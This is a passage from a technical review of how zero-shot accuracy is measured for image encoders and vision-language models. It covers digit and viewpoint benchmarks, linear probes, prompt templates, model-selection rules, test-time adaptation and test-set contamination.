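| B/32 | OpenAI, 400 million | 63.4% | 48.3% | 31.6% | 99.4% |
| B/32 | LAION, 400 million | 62.9% | 37.4% | 30.4% | 99.6% |
| B/32 | LAION, 2.3 billion | 65.6% | 63.3% | 41.7% | 99.3% |
| B/16 | OpenAI, 400 million | 68.3% | 51.8% | 52.0% | 99.4% |
| B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 67.1% | 66.3% | 34.1% | 99.5% |
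| L/14 | OpenAI, 400 million | 75.5% | 76.4% | 58.5% | 99.6% |
| L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 72.8% | 76.1% | 49.5% | 99.6% |
| L/14 | LAION, 2.3 billion | 75.3% | 54.1% | 40.8% | 99.7% |
| H/14 | LAION, 2.3 billion | 78.0% | 72.8% | 52.5% | 99.6% |
| g/14 | LAION, 2.3 billion | 76.7% | 68.5% | 39.3% | 99.5% |

Increasing the training data from 400 million to 2.3 billion pairs and training for longer raised the small B/32 model's MNIST score by 26 points but lowered the L/14 model's by 22. The L/14 model's ImageNet score still went up.

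One plausible reason is that almost nothing in the training data rewards a model for reading scanned digits. Its MNIST score would then be a side effect of learning other things and could vary a lot between training runs. When Cherti and colleagues trained one model twice, its two ImageNet scores differed by only 0.4 points. They gave no MNIST scores for the repeat, so it is unclear how much of the 22-point drop was due to chance.

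The measurements are also unreliable. Another table in the same paper gives the g/14 model 60.3% on SVHN, 21 points more than the figure above. It also gives the B/32 model trained on 2.3 billion pairs 67.7% on MNIST instead of 63.3%. The paper doesn't explain the differences. Different wording of the class names could be the cause, and it might also help explain why OpenAI's L/14 model scores 76.4% here when Radford and colleagues reported 88.4% for CLIP.

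Fine-tuning removed nearly all of this variation. Cherti and colleagues trained each model on labelled images from eight datasets at once, including MNIST and SVHN, and every model then scored above 99% on MNIST and 95% on SVHN.

They also tried mixing the old and new weights,

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}},$$

with $\alpha$ chosen so that ImageNet accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point. With mixed weights, the model with the worst MNIST score went from 37.4% to 98.2%, and its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 62.9% to 62.3%. A poor zero-shot score therefore says little about what a model could learn from labelled examples. The model had room for digits all along.

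### Asking for the camera angle

Cherti and colleagues also tested five LAION models on small NORB, and all five did about as well as random guessing. They scored between 11.0% and 11.7% at naming the elevation, where chance is 11.1%, and between 5.5% and 5.9% at naming the azimuth, where chance is 5.6%.

The task was to name the camera angle, regardless of the toy, so this result does not show a failure to recognise toys from unfamiliar angles. In Hinton and colleagues' viewpoint test, models instead had to identify the kind of toy from different angles.

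A model can be perfect at one of these tasks and hopeless at the other. Suppose an image encoder $g$ ignores azimuth completely, so that

$$g(x_{0^\circ}) = g(x_{20^\circ}) = \dots = g(x_{340^\circ})$$

for the 18 pictures of a toy that differ only in azimuth. If those features identify the toy's category, a classifier using them would make no mistakes on the azimuth version of Hinton's test. It would also score exactly 1 in 18 at naming the azimuth, because it would give the same answer for all 18 pictures. The chance-level scores are therefore no evidence that web-trained models have trouble with new viewpoints.

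The azimuth labels are also unfair to a zero-shot model because the toys started in different positions on the turntable, so a person with only the list of angles couldn't reliably name the azimuth either. The elevation labels are consistent, but the nine classes are just 5 degrees apart, and camera height rarely appears in captions.

The models had similar trouble with other things that captions leave out. On KITTI, a set of street scenes, they had to choose among four ranges for the distance to the nearest vehicle. Scores ranged from 11.1% to 27.1%, and the H/14 model, the best of the five on ImageNet, scored lowest. The models did somewhat better at counting objects in computer-generated scenes, scoring 15.0% to 33.2% with eight classes, possibly because captions do mention numbers of things ("two dogs").

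Radford and colleagues had already warned that CLIP could perform close to randomly on tasks unlikely to appear in its training data, such as estimating the distance to the nearest car.

### Three explanations for the low digit scores

A model might misread MNIST because the images are unfamiliar, because its features lack the information to tell digits apart, or because the class names don't connect to the features. A linear probe helps separate these possibilities. Researchers freeze the image encoder and train only a linear classifier on its features, using labelled images from the target dataset.

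A probe and a zero-shot classifier work in much the same way. Leaving aside details of scaling, they choose

$$\hat{k}_{\text{zero-shot}} = \arg\max_k \; t_k \cdot g(x), \qquad \hat{k}_{\text{probe}} = \arg\max_k \; \big(w_k \cdot g(x) + b_k\big).$$

The text encoder produces the vector $t_k$ from the name of class $k$. The probe learns $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$ from labelled images. If the probe scores much higher than the zero-shot classifier, the image features contain the information needed to separate the classes, but the vectors $t_k$ separate them poorly.

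*MIEB* (2025), a benchmark of image encoders, counts linear probing as zero-shot because the encoder's features don't change. By that definition, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on MNIST would be 99.2%, its score with a linear probe. But the probe is trained on MNIST's labelled training images, so most other definitions would exclude this score.

A probe trained on CLIP's image features scored 99.2% on MNIST without any change to the encoder's weights, so missing information in those features doesn't explain CLIP's lower score with class names. The probe made about 93% fewer errors than CLIP did with class names.

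The 60,000 labelled examples only partly explain the probe's accuracy. Logistic regression on raw pixels, which is the same kind of classifier trained on the same labels, got 7.5% of the digits wrong, compared with 0.8% for the probe on CLIP's features. The features must therefore present the digits in a form that is easier to classify than raw pixels. This is not unique to CLIP, since the best of 56 other encoders got only 1.1% wrong.

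CLIP's training data contained almost no images like MNIST scans, yet the probe result shows that its encoder produced excellent features for them. The unfamiliarity may instead reduce accuracy when the image is matched to text. Contrastive training moves an image's vector towards the vector of its caption, but hardly any caption containing "seven" came with a white, handwritten 7 on a black background, so nothing in training would have put such an image close to the right word.

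Results on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers in street photographs, suggest that unfamiliar-looking images are not the only reason for the low scores. Street photographs are common on the web, but nine of the ten models in the table scored lower on SVHN than on MNIST. This comparison is only suggestive because SVHN is a harder dataset, with blur and neighbouring digits. Still, the photographs were legible enough for every model to score above 95% after fine-tuning.

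The best-supported explanation for the digit results is that the models connect image features poorly to class names. Cherti and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment also supports this. They kept the classifier built from the class names fixed and trained only the image encoder, so the vectors for the ten digits were usable once the encoder mapped images near them.

The same gap appears in chat models that accept pictures. These usually have an image encoder, a small projection that converts the encoder's features into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained probes at each of these stages and compared the probes' results with the models' written answers. They also trained probes on shuffled labels to check that a probe could not score well by memorising its training data.

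LLaVA-NEXT, an open chat model from 2024, shows how large the loss can be. Its accuracy at naming dog breeds was as follows.

| Where Chandhok and colleagues measured | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|
| Probe on the image encoder | 90.4% |
| Probe after the projection | 87.2% |
| Probe on the language model's output | 37.5% |
| Written answer | 31.0% |

Most of the loss occurred inside the language model. A larger language model helped, but the biggest version, with 34 billion weights, still answered only 49.4% correctly. Chandhok and colleagues found that 0.17% of the data used to teach LLaVA models to answer questions about pictures concerned dog breeds. For everyday categories such as those in the Pascal VOC dataset, the smaller model's written answers were 94.1% correct, close to the 97.3% from a probe on its image encoder.

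CLIP also scored lower with class names than with a probe, even though it has no language model in which visual information could be lost. In a test of counting one to four objects, a probe trained on CLIP's features scored 93.5%, while matching images to class names scored 49.0%.

This evidence doesn't settle the matter for small NORB. Cherti and colleagues report linear-probe results only for ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and an average over a group of other datasets, so we can't tell how much information about camera angle their features contain. Chandhok and colleagues found that probes on image features did poorly at spatial relations, such as whether one object is above or to the left of another. Camera position is a different question, but their finding makes missing information a serious possibility for NORB, though not for MNIST.

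### Newer encoders and different tests

Image encoders have improved a great deal since 2022, though not necessarily at recognizing digits. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of encoders that Google DeepMind trained on 10 billion images. The largest scored 85.0% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's older L/14 model. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, it scored 88.0%, compared with 69.9% for the L/14 model.

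ObjectNet is closer to Hinton's viewpoint test than the NORB camera-angle task, because models must identify the object rather than the camera angle. The scores suggest that web-trained encoders have become much better at recognising common objects from odd angles, although ObjectNet varies the background as well as the viewpoint.

The main zero-shot comparison in *SigLIP 2* covers ImageNet and its variants, ObjectNet, and image-caption matching, but not MNIST, SVHN or small NORB. Readers can't infer the missing scores from the gains on ImageNet, because among the 2022 models, better ImageNet accuracy often came with worse digit reading.

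Recent work on chat models has moved to tests designed to show why a model fails. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models depend on having a name for what they see. They showed a model two pictures of shapes, marked one shape in the first, and asked the model to find the same shape among four in the second. Some questions used ten common shapes, such as stars and circles, and others used squiggles that a program drew at random.

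Qwen3-VL-8B, an open chat model, matched 99.7% of the common shapes and 57.1% of the squiggles. Guessing would give 25%. When Shahgir and colleagues told it to think step by step, its accuracy on squiggles dropped to 37.7%. Its reasoning consisted of vague or invented descriptions, which led it to wrong answers.

The model's internal features were much better than its answers. Shahgir and colleagues compared the features of the marked shape with those of the four candidates and picked the most similar, which was the right squiggle 86.1% of the time. Unlike a linear probe, this method involves no training, so it can't have learned the task from labels. However, the figure comes from the network layer where the method worked best, which overstates the result a little.

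Teaching the models made-up names for the squiggles substantially improved matching. Training directly on the matching task worked even better, and those models relied less on names. Both results suggest that the failure comes from the models' training, and that their design can support visual comparison.

Names explain less of the difference for faces, because part of the problem was in the features themselves. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 83.9% of celebrities and 65.7% of computer-generated strangers, while comparing features matched 92.8% and 74.1%.

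A lack of words can't explain the poor result on MNIST, because digits have common names. That explanation fits small NORB better, since "truck" is a common word but there is no common word for a truck seen from an azimuth of 140 degrees and an elevation of 35 degrees.

### Rotated letters

A model that can name a familiar object may still be poor at judging its shape. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed chat models two images and asked whether rotating the first could give the second. Genuine rotations and pairs showing different things each counted for half the score, so guessing gives 50%.

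Their images included photographs and sketches from PACS, a dataset of seven kinds of object in four styles. They also included handwritten characters from Omniglot, which has 1,623 characters from 50 scripts, including rare ones such as Glagolitic.

| Images | Rotation | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90°, 180° or 270° | 99.5% | 92.7% | 64.6% |
| Sketches of objects | 90°, 180° or 270° | 92.3% | 86.5% | 52.8% |
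| Times New Roman letters | 10° to 90° | 74.3% | 89.3% | 65.8% |
| Handwritten English letters | 10° to 90° | 67.8% | 68.3% | 56.0% |
| Omniglot characters | 10° to 90° | 75.6% | 76.9% | 56.6% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar content instead of geometry. The drop from photographs to sketches supports this conclusion, since both rows use the same kinds of objects and angles. They also report that accuracy within Omniglot was higher for familiar scripts such as Latin than for rare ones such as Grantha.

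Other results in the table fit the familiarity explanation less well. GPT-5.2 did no better on Times New Roman, which is very common on the web, than on Omniglot. All three models did worse on handwritten English letters than on Omniglot's mostly foreign ones. The photograph and letter tests used different angles as well as different content, so it is unclear how much of the gap between them is due to familiarity.

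The accuracies also depend on how readily a model answers "yes". GPT-5.2 accepted 53.4% of the genuine rotations in Times New Roman and rejected 95.1% of the false ones. On Omniglot it accepted 70.2% and rejected 80.9%. Its overall scores on the two are almost equal, but it answered "yes" much more often when the characters were unfamiliar. Qwen3-VL-30B answered "no" to nearly every question, which is why several of its scores are close to 50%.

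GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer their developers' newest models, and newer ones may do better. The tests also don't measure whether these models can read a tilted letter, since a model could identify both images as a K and still give the wrong answer about the rotation. Qiu and colleagues found that accuracy was higher when they asked whether two images contained the same object than when they asked whether one was a rotated version of the other. The same distinction applies to small NORB, where identifying a toy as a truck is different from determining which way it is facing.

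## Which choices by the evaluator change a zero-shot score?

The same model can get very different zero-shot scores on the same dataset, as the two SVHN scores for Cherti and colleagues' largest model show. The evaluator's choices that can affect a score include which trained network to test, how often to look at the test data, how to word the class names, how to supply the inputs, and what to compare the result with.

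### Choosing a network

Training depends on settings the network doesn't learn, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step and when to stop. Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the network that does best on labelled images held back from training. In domain generalisation, the developer has no images from the target domain, so it isn't obvious which images to hold back.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared three rules for this choice. For example, the source domains might be photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the target domain might be sketches.

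Under source validation, the developer holds back some images from each source domain and keeps the network that classifies them best. This assumes that the target is similar enough to the sources for the networks to rank in the same order on both.

Under source-domain hold-out, the developer applies the leave-one-domain-out procedure to only the three source domains, training on two and testing on the third each time. The developer then picks the settings with the best average score and retrains with them on all three domains. This assumes that sketches differ from the source domains in roughly the way the source domains differ from one another.

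Under target validation, the developer keeps the network that does best on labelled sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this "oracle" selection and don't consider it a valid benchmark, because it needs data the developer is supposed to lack. They included it for comparison but allowed each method only 20 evaluations on the target, one for each combination of settings.

They used their testing framework, DomainBed, to apply these rules to nine training methods on seven datasets. They repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. One of the nine methods was ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the labelled source images and minimises the average error. The table compares ERM with IRM, the method designed to ignore misleading clues such as colour, and with the best specialised method under each rule.

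| Selection rule | Rotated MNIST, ordinary / IRM | Colored MNIST, ordinary / IRM | Seven datasets, ordinary / best specialised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 98.0% / 97.9% | 52.0% / 51.8% | 67.0% / 67.2% |
| Source-domain hold-out | 98.0% / 97.7% | 34.2% / 36.3% | 63.8% / 64.7% |
| Target validation | 98.1% / 97.9% | 58.5% / 70.2% | 68.9% / 69.4% |

The rule hardly mattered on Rotated MNIST, but on Colored MNIST, IRM looked either useless or nearly 12 points better than ordinary training, depending on the rule. Source-domain hold-out led to scores below the 50% expected from guessing. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so after setting aside the target and one source, the developer has a single domain left to train on. The link between colour and label is constant within that domain, so these trial runs are probably a poor guide to training on two domains.

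No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any selection rule, but changing the rule moved ordinary training's average by 5.1 points. Most of that change came from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, ordinary training's average still ranged from 68.7% to 70.7% depending on the rule. A paper that selected its new method on target data and its baseline on source data could therefore report an improvement that came entirely from the difference in selection rules.

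Ordinary training did well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, varied the training images and tuned carefully. On Rotated MNIST, they also used all the digits and assigned different ones to each angle. The usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits to every angle, so a network tested at 30 degrees has already trained on the same handwritten digits at 15 degrees.

Ordinary training scored 95.6% at 0 degrees, 96.7% at 75 degrees, and about 99% at the four angles between them. These scores lack the unexplained dip at 45 degrees in Kumagai and Iwata's results, so they are better evidence that extrapolating to a new angle is harder than interpolating.

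### Does ordinary training still hold up?

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) later strengthened the baseline in *ERM++* by also tuning the length of training, the choice of pre-trained weights and the averaging of weights during training. On five datasets, these changes raised the score for ordinary training from 64.2% to 68.9% with ResNet-50, and from 61.1% to 78.6% with a transformer. Some of the gain came from better pre-trained weights, so a new method that starts from such weights might beat the older baseline partly because of them.

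*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) says that DomainBed's procedure has become the usual standard and that results in the field are highly sensitive to the evaluation procedure. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on data that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and used source validation for all model selection.

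They conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ordinary training. That fits their results on judging whether a speaker's opinion is positive, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%. It fits less well on two other tasks, where the best method beat ordinary training by 5.1 points (recognising actions in kitchen videos with sound) and 8.3 points (diagnosing faults in motors). No method was best on every task. MBCD, the best on the kitchen videos, did slightly worse than ordinary training on motors. Training on the target domain gave 99.9% on motors, compared with 78.2% for the best method without target data.

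*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that ordinary training, which pools the sources, is not the best strategy when the right label for the same input changes between domains, as it does in Colored MNIST. In that case, a model that uses information about the domain can do strictly better.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* that no selection rule based on source data can be best for every target. Suppose two saved versions of a network disagree about one image. One target domain could contain only this image, with the first version's answer as the correct label, and another could contain only this image, with the second version's answer as the correct label. The source data are the same in both cases, so the developer can't use them to decide which version to keep. Real domains are less contrived,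 so source validation can still work in practice, but only if the target is related to the sources in some way.

Choosing between saved versions of a network with nearly equal source accuracy can change target accuracy. One set of experiments covered 540 training runs, with 51 versions saved in each. One rule picked the version with the highest source accuracy. The other considered only versions within half a point of that accuracy and picked the one with the most reliable probabilities. The second rule made little difference on average, but it lowered target accuracy by at least one point in 76 runs.

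Without the accuracy limit, choosing the version whose confidence best matched its accuracy performed very poorly. On OfficeHome, this method selected the version saved before any fine-tuning in 94.4% of runs, and target accuracy averaged 2.55%. Those versions' confidence presumably matched their accuracy well because both were low.

*Moment Alignment* defends selection on target data as more realistic, since few people would deploy a model without checking it on at least a small sample from the target. That reasonably describes many deployments, but a developer who has labelled target examples is no longer in a strict zero-shot setting. A method also usually scores higher when the evaluator tries more combinations of settings for it. To save time, *Moment Alignment* tested five per method instead of the 20 that DomainBed recommends.

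### Tuning on the test data

Web-trained models have no separate source and target domains in this sense, but their developers can still tune them on the test data. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked CLIP's performance on full validation sets while developing it. They call this unrealistic for true zero-shot use, because the sets often had thousands of labelled examples.

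Repeated checking can raise a score in two ways. One is luck. If a setting has a true accuracy of $a$, its measured accuracy on $n$ images varies with a standard deviation of about

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good settings whose measurement errors are independent. The best score will exceed the true accuracy by about 1.87 standard errors on average. If the true accuracy is 80%, that is 0.75 percentage points with 10,000 test images and 7.5 points with 100. In practice, similar settings tend to fail on the same images, so the effect is smaller.

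The other way is to find settings that really do suit the test dataset. A larger test set doesn't prevent this, and the advantage may disappear on a new dataset.

Radford and colleagues found that, on the typical dataset, a linear probe needed only about 5.4 labelled examples per class to match CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. A developer with a full validation set of a few thousand labelled examples could therefore often have trained a better classifier on it.

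The choice of datasets can also favour a model. Radford and colleagues describe their main collection of 27 datasets as "undeniably co-adapted" with CLIP's development. With linear probes, CLIP's lead over the best earlier model averaged 5 points on this collection, nearly double its 2.6-point lead on a standard collection of 12 datasets that other researchers had put together. Radford and colleagues had a fair reason for including more tasks, because the standard collection favoured skills close to ImageNet's.

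Methods that adapt during the test are harder to tune because they have extra settings, such as the number of updates, and no labelled target data for choosing them. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), which covers medical images, found performance highly sensitive to these settings. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024) tested ways of choosing settings without test labels. Most worked reasonably well in most cases, but the only selection methods that did consistently well used some labelled test images or the original training data.

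One practical solution is to tune on shifts not used for testing. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends choosing all settings on the kinds of damage set aside for development in ImageNet-C, then keeping them fixed for the other test datasets.

### Wording the classes

CLIP builds its classifier from text, so the evaluator has to choose that text. A bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and a "boxer" in a set of pet photographs is a dog, though CLIP might match the word to an athlete. Captions are also rarely single words.

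Radford and colleagues therefore put each name into a template, such as "A photo of a {label}." This raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points. Averaging over 80 templates, such as "A photo of a big {label}", added another 3.5. For a set of templates $T$, the vector for class $k$ becomes

$$t_k = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{\tau \in T} e_{\text{text}}\big(\tau(k)\big),$$

where $\tau(k)$ is the template with the class name filled in and $e_{\text{text}}$ is the text encoder. The evaluator computes this average once, so classifying an image costs no more than before. Across 36 datasets, better wording and averaging gained almost five points, about as much as using four times more computation.

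Radford and colleagues tailored some of the wording to specific datasets. They added "a type of pet" for pets, described satellite images as satellite photos, and put quotation marks around numbers that CLIP had to read. These details are legitimate information about the task, but an evaluator who tries several versions and keeps the one that scores best is tuning on the test. Radford and colleagues also had to supply names for some flowers and traffic signs, because the released datasets identified the classes only by number.

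Newer models' zero-shot scores still depend on wording. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) tested SigLIP 2 on ImageNet with different class names and prompt templates.

| Text for each class | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original WordNet name alone | 81.1% |
| Revised name alone | 83.4% |
| "a origami {name}" | 79.9% |
| "itap of a {name}" (short for "I took a picture") | 84.5% |
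| Average of seven templates | 85.0% |
| Best template for each class, chosen with the test labels | 90.0% |

Revising the names helped more than averaging the templates, which added only 1.6 points to the score with the revised names. Even so, the choice of template could change the score by nearly five points, more than the gap between some competing models.

The 90.0% figure shows that choosing wording by test accuracy can be misleading. For the class "polecat", the origami template scored 84% and the next best 52%, although ImageNet has no pictures of origami polecats. Only 32% of the images in that class are correctly labelled, so the origami template probably scored highest by matching the wrong labels and would be a poor choice for finding real polecats.

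The size of the text encoder also affects the score. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) paired five sizes of image encoder with six sizes of text encoder and trained every pair on two sets of captioned images. For most image encoders, zero-shot accuracy rose with text encoder size up to a point and then fell. Linear-probe accuracy on the same image encoders did not fall in this way.

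The larger text encoders fitted the training captions too closely. Char and colleagues fixed this by applying stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, to the text encoder alone. Their training sets had about 3 million and 12 million pairs, far fewer than CLIP's 400 million, so the effect may be weaker in large models. With the larger set, the biggest image encoder showed no decline. A lower zero-shot score doesn't necessarily mean the image encoder is worse.

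### Supplying the test images

For a model that recomputes its normalisation statistics from each test batch, the evaluator's choice of batches becomes part of the test.

Suppose one channel in a network responds to white fur, and its mean over a mixed batch is 1 with a standard deviation of 2. If a polar bear image produces a value of 6, normalization changes it to $(6-1)/2 = 2.5$, a strong signal. If every image in the batch shows a polar bear, the mean is about 6 and the same value becomes about 0. Normalization has then removed the feature that identifies the animal, as if it were part of the domain shift.

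*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) lists two other causes of bad statistics: very small batches and batches that mix several kinds of shift. It found that networks with group or layer normalisation, which don't depend on the rest of the batch, were more stable.

Larger batches help some methods more consistently than others. Guha Majumdar and Saha tried different batch sizes on 12 combinations of damage and severity. Recomputing the statistics worked better with larger batches in all 12. Tent, which also takes gradient steps, improved steadily in only five. In the other seven, its accuracy peaked with batches of 128 images and fell slightly at 512, perhaps because larger batches mean fewer steps for the same number of images.

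*The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite extreme, supplying ImageNet-C images one at a time, either in random order or grouped by class. SAR and DeYO in the table are later methods that try to learn only from reliable predictions.

| Method | Random order, average | Class blocks, average | Random order, fog only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1% | 24.9% | 1.5% |
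| EATA | 38.2% | 30.8% | 45.6% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 35.9% | 33.6% |
| DeYO | 42.9% | 43.2% | 18.9% |

EATA lost more than seven points when the same images arrived in blocks instead of shuffled, while the other three methods barely changed. This drop was enough to move EATA from above SAR to below it.

The averages also hide complete failures. Tent scored 69.8% on brighter images but almost nothing on fog. In up to two thirds of 100 runs on fog, some recent methods collapsed to predicting only a few classes.

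Hwang and colleagues' own method, OriTTA, never collapsed on fog, and it averaged 49.6% in random order. Before the test, it uses the trained classifier to fix a target position for each class's features. During the test, it stores one image per predicted class and restores the original weights if it starts assigning too many of the stored images to the same few classes. Hwang and colleagues used the same settings throughout, which makes the results more convincing than if they had tuned the method for each kind of stream.

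### Choosing a comparison

CLIP's 76.2% on ImageNet can look excellent or mediocre depending on what the evaluator compares it with. The table uses figures from Radford and colleagues' paper.

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing among 1,000 classes | 0.1% |
| Original ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet's labels | About 76% |
| CLIP with class names | 76.2% |
| Linear probe on CLIP's features | 85.4% |
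| Best trained model at the time | 88.4% |

The meaning of a zero-shot score depends on the baseline. Comparing the score with chance shows whether the model can do the task at all. Matching ResNet-50 shows that class names can replace 1.28 million labelled images, at least against a 2015 network design. The probe shows that CLIP's features can support a score about nine points higher than the one obtained with class names. Comparison with the best trained model shows how much accuracy a user gives up by not collecting labels.

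A zero-shot score looks better when it is compared with a weak baseline. CLIP beat a linear classifier on ResNet-50's features on 16 of 27 datasets, but Radford and colleagues note that this baseline was well below the best available results on most of the 27. On MNIST, CLIP scored below even logistic regression on raw pixels.

People are also sometimes a weak baseline. Five people who named 37 breeds of cat and dog without seeing examples averaged 53.7%, while CLIP scored 93.5%. One example picture per breed raised the people's average to 75.7%. They could answer "I don't know", and most of the improvement came on pictures they had been unsure about. Their first score was therefore low partly because they didn't know the names of the breeds.

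For a method that fine-tunes a web-trained model, the most informative comparison may be with the same model without fine-tuning. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) reports scores with and without fine-tuning for an open version of CLIP. The TerraIncognita dataset in the table contains photographs from wildlife cameras, and each camera location is a domain.

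| Version of the model | PACS | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|
| Class names, no fine-tuning | 97.0% | 33.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the source domains | 85.2% | 39.0% |
| CLIPood, a specialised method | 96.8% | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the target domain | 97.2% | 92.4% |

On PACS, CLIPood scored nearly 12 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning but no higher than the unmodified model, so it had mostly avoided the damage that fine-tuning can do. On TerraIncognita, training on the source data raised CLIPood's score 25 points above the unmodified model's, but it remained far below that of a model trained on the target.

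Errors in the test labels can change which model ranks first. Volkov and colleagues found that SigLIP 2 scored slightly higher than OpenCLIP on the full ImageNet validation set (85.0% against 84.4%), but slightly lower on the 73% of images whose labels had passed a check (92.9% against 93.2%). Differences this small are weak evidence that either model is better.

### What to disclose

To make a zero-shot score interpretable, a report should give:

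- the data used to choose the network and its settings, and the number of combinations tried;
- any use of the test dataset during development, including unlabelled images and checks of the score;
- the exact class names and templates, and how the evaluator chose them;
- for a model that adapts during the test, the batch size, the order of the images, and when the model returns to its original weights;
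- the score on each dataset and domain, with its variation over repeated runs;
- the chance level, and scores for a simple supervised classifier, a linear probe on the same features, and a model fully trained on the target.

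## How much of a zero-shot score comes from similar training data?

Web training data may contain something very similar to a test item. Suppose a test set contains a photograph of a brass 7 on a blue door. The training data might include the same photograph, perhaps cropped or resized. They might instead include another picture of that door, or thousands of pictures of other brass numerals but none of that door.

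A copy or close equivalent of a test item is contamination. The other numerals in the training data give the model domain familiarity, which is an advantage from training on the same kind of data. It can help a forecasting model as much as an image classifier. Familiarity is harmless if the model is only needed to read house numbers, but it becomes a problem when people take a high score as evidence that the model could handle a kind of image that was not in its training data.

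### Searching for copies

Radford and colleagues left any copies of test images in CLIP's training data and estimated their effect on its scores after training. To remove the copies beforehand, they would have had to know every future test set in advance or retrain for each new one. For each of 35 test datasets, they ran a duplicate detector, looked through the closest matches and set a similarity threshold. The threshold split each test set into images that overlapped with the training data and "clean" images that did not.

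Their estimate of the inflation is the accuracy on the whole test set minus the accuracy on the clean images. If a share $r$ of the test images overlap, then

$$a_{\text{all}} - a_{\text{clean}} = r\,(a_{\text{overlap}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

The median overlap with CLIP's training data was 2.2%. The largest estimated gain in accuracy from overlap was 0.6 percentage points, on Birdsnap, a dataset of photographs of 500 kinds of bird. Birdsnap's overlap was 12.1%, so CLIP must have been about 5 points more accurate on the overlapping photographs than on the rest. On a dataset with the median overlap, a 20-point advantage on the overlapping images would raise the overall score by 0.44 points.

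Country211 had the largest overlap, 21.5%. The task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, and the test images come from a public photo collection that also supplied part of CLIP's training data. The estimated gain was only 0.2 points. Many of the duplicates had captions that did not mention the location, so CLIP was trained on those pictures without the answers.

Cherti and colleagues made a simpler check on the open LAION data. They computed a perceptual hash for each image, a short code based on its coarse pattern of light and dark, which often stays the same after small changes such as blurring or resizing. About 1% of ImageNet's test images had a matching code in LAION-400M, as did 5.15% of ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes. When they removed the matching drawings from the test, the accuracy of their H/14 model went from 66.57% to 66.59%.

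This check is weaker than it looks because the H/14 model trained on LAION-2B, which is larger than the collection searched and came from a separate run of the same collecting procedure. The search could therefore miss copies the model had seen and flag drawings it hadn't seen. The hashes also matched some unrelated drawings that shared only a plain background.

Another duplicate detector gave different numbers on almost the same data. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) compared images by their CLIP features. They found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images and 0.14% of ImageNet test images.

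Missed copies push the estimated inflation towards zero because they make $r$ too small and, when counted as "clean" images, raise $a_{\text{clean}}$. Suppose 10% of a test set has copies in the training data, and a model scores 90% on those images and 70% on the rest. Its overall score is 72%, which is 2 points too high. If the detector finds only a fifth of the copies, the supposedly clean images score 71.6%, and the estimated inflation is less than 0.4 points. Radford and colleagues could not check how many copies their detector had missed among 400 million images.

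The overlapping images may also be easier or harder than the others for reasons unrelated to the overlap. In Kinetics-700, a set of video clips, many of the detected duplicates were black frames between scenes. CLIP scored about 20 points lower on the overlapping images, presumably because a black frame contains nothing to recognise.

### Training on a known number of copies

Researchers who add copies of a test set to the training data themselves don't need a detector to find them. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Each copy contains 5,000 competition mathematics problems with written solutions, or about 1.4 million tokens (words or parts of words).

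Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test set scored about the same as models that had seen none, which could solve hardly any of the problems. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped almost to the maximum. For the largest model, which had 344 million weights, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text. A web crawl would probably not contain that much of one test set by accident.

Schaeffer and colleagues then altered the test problems, either rewording each problem but keeping its numbers, or keeping the wording but changing the numbers and the answer. Accuracy on both versions was between 0% and 0.04%, even for models that had trained on 316 copies. The models had memorised the text of the solutions without learning any usable mathematics.

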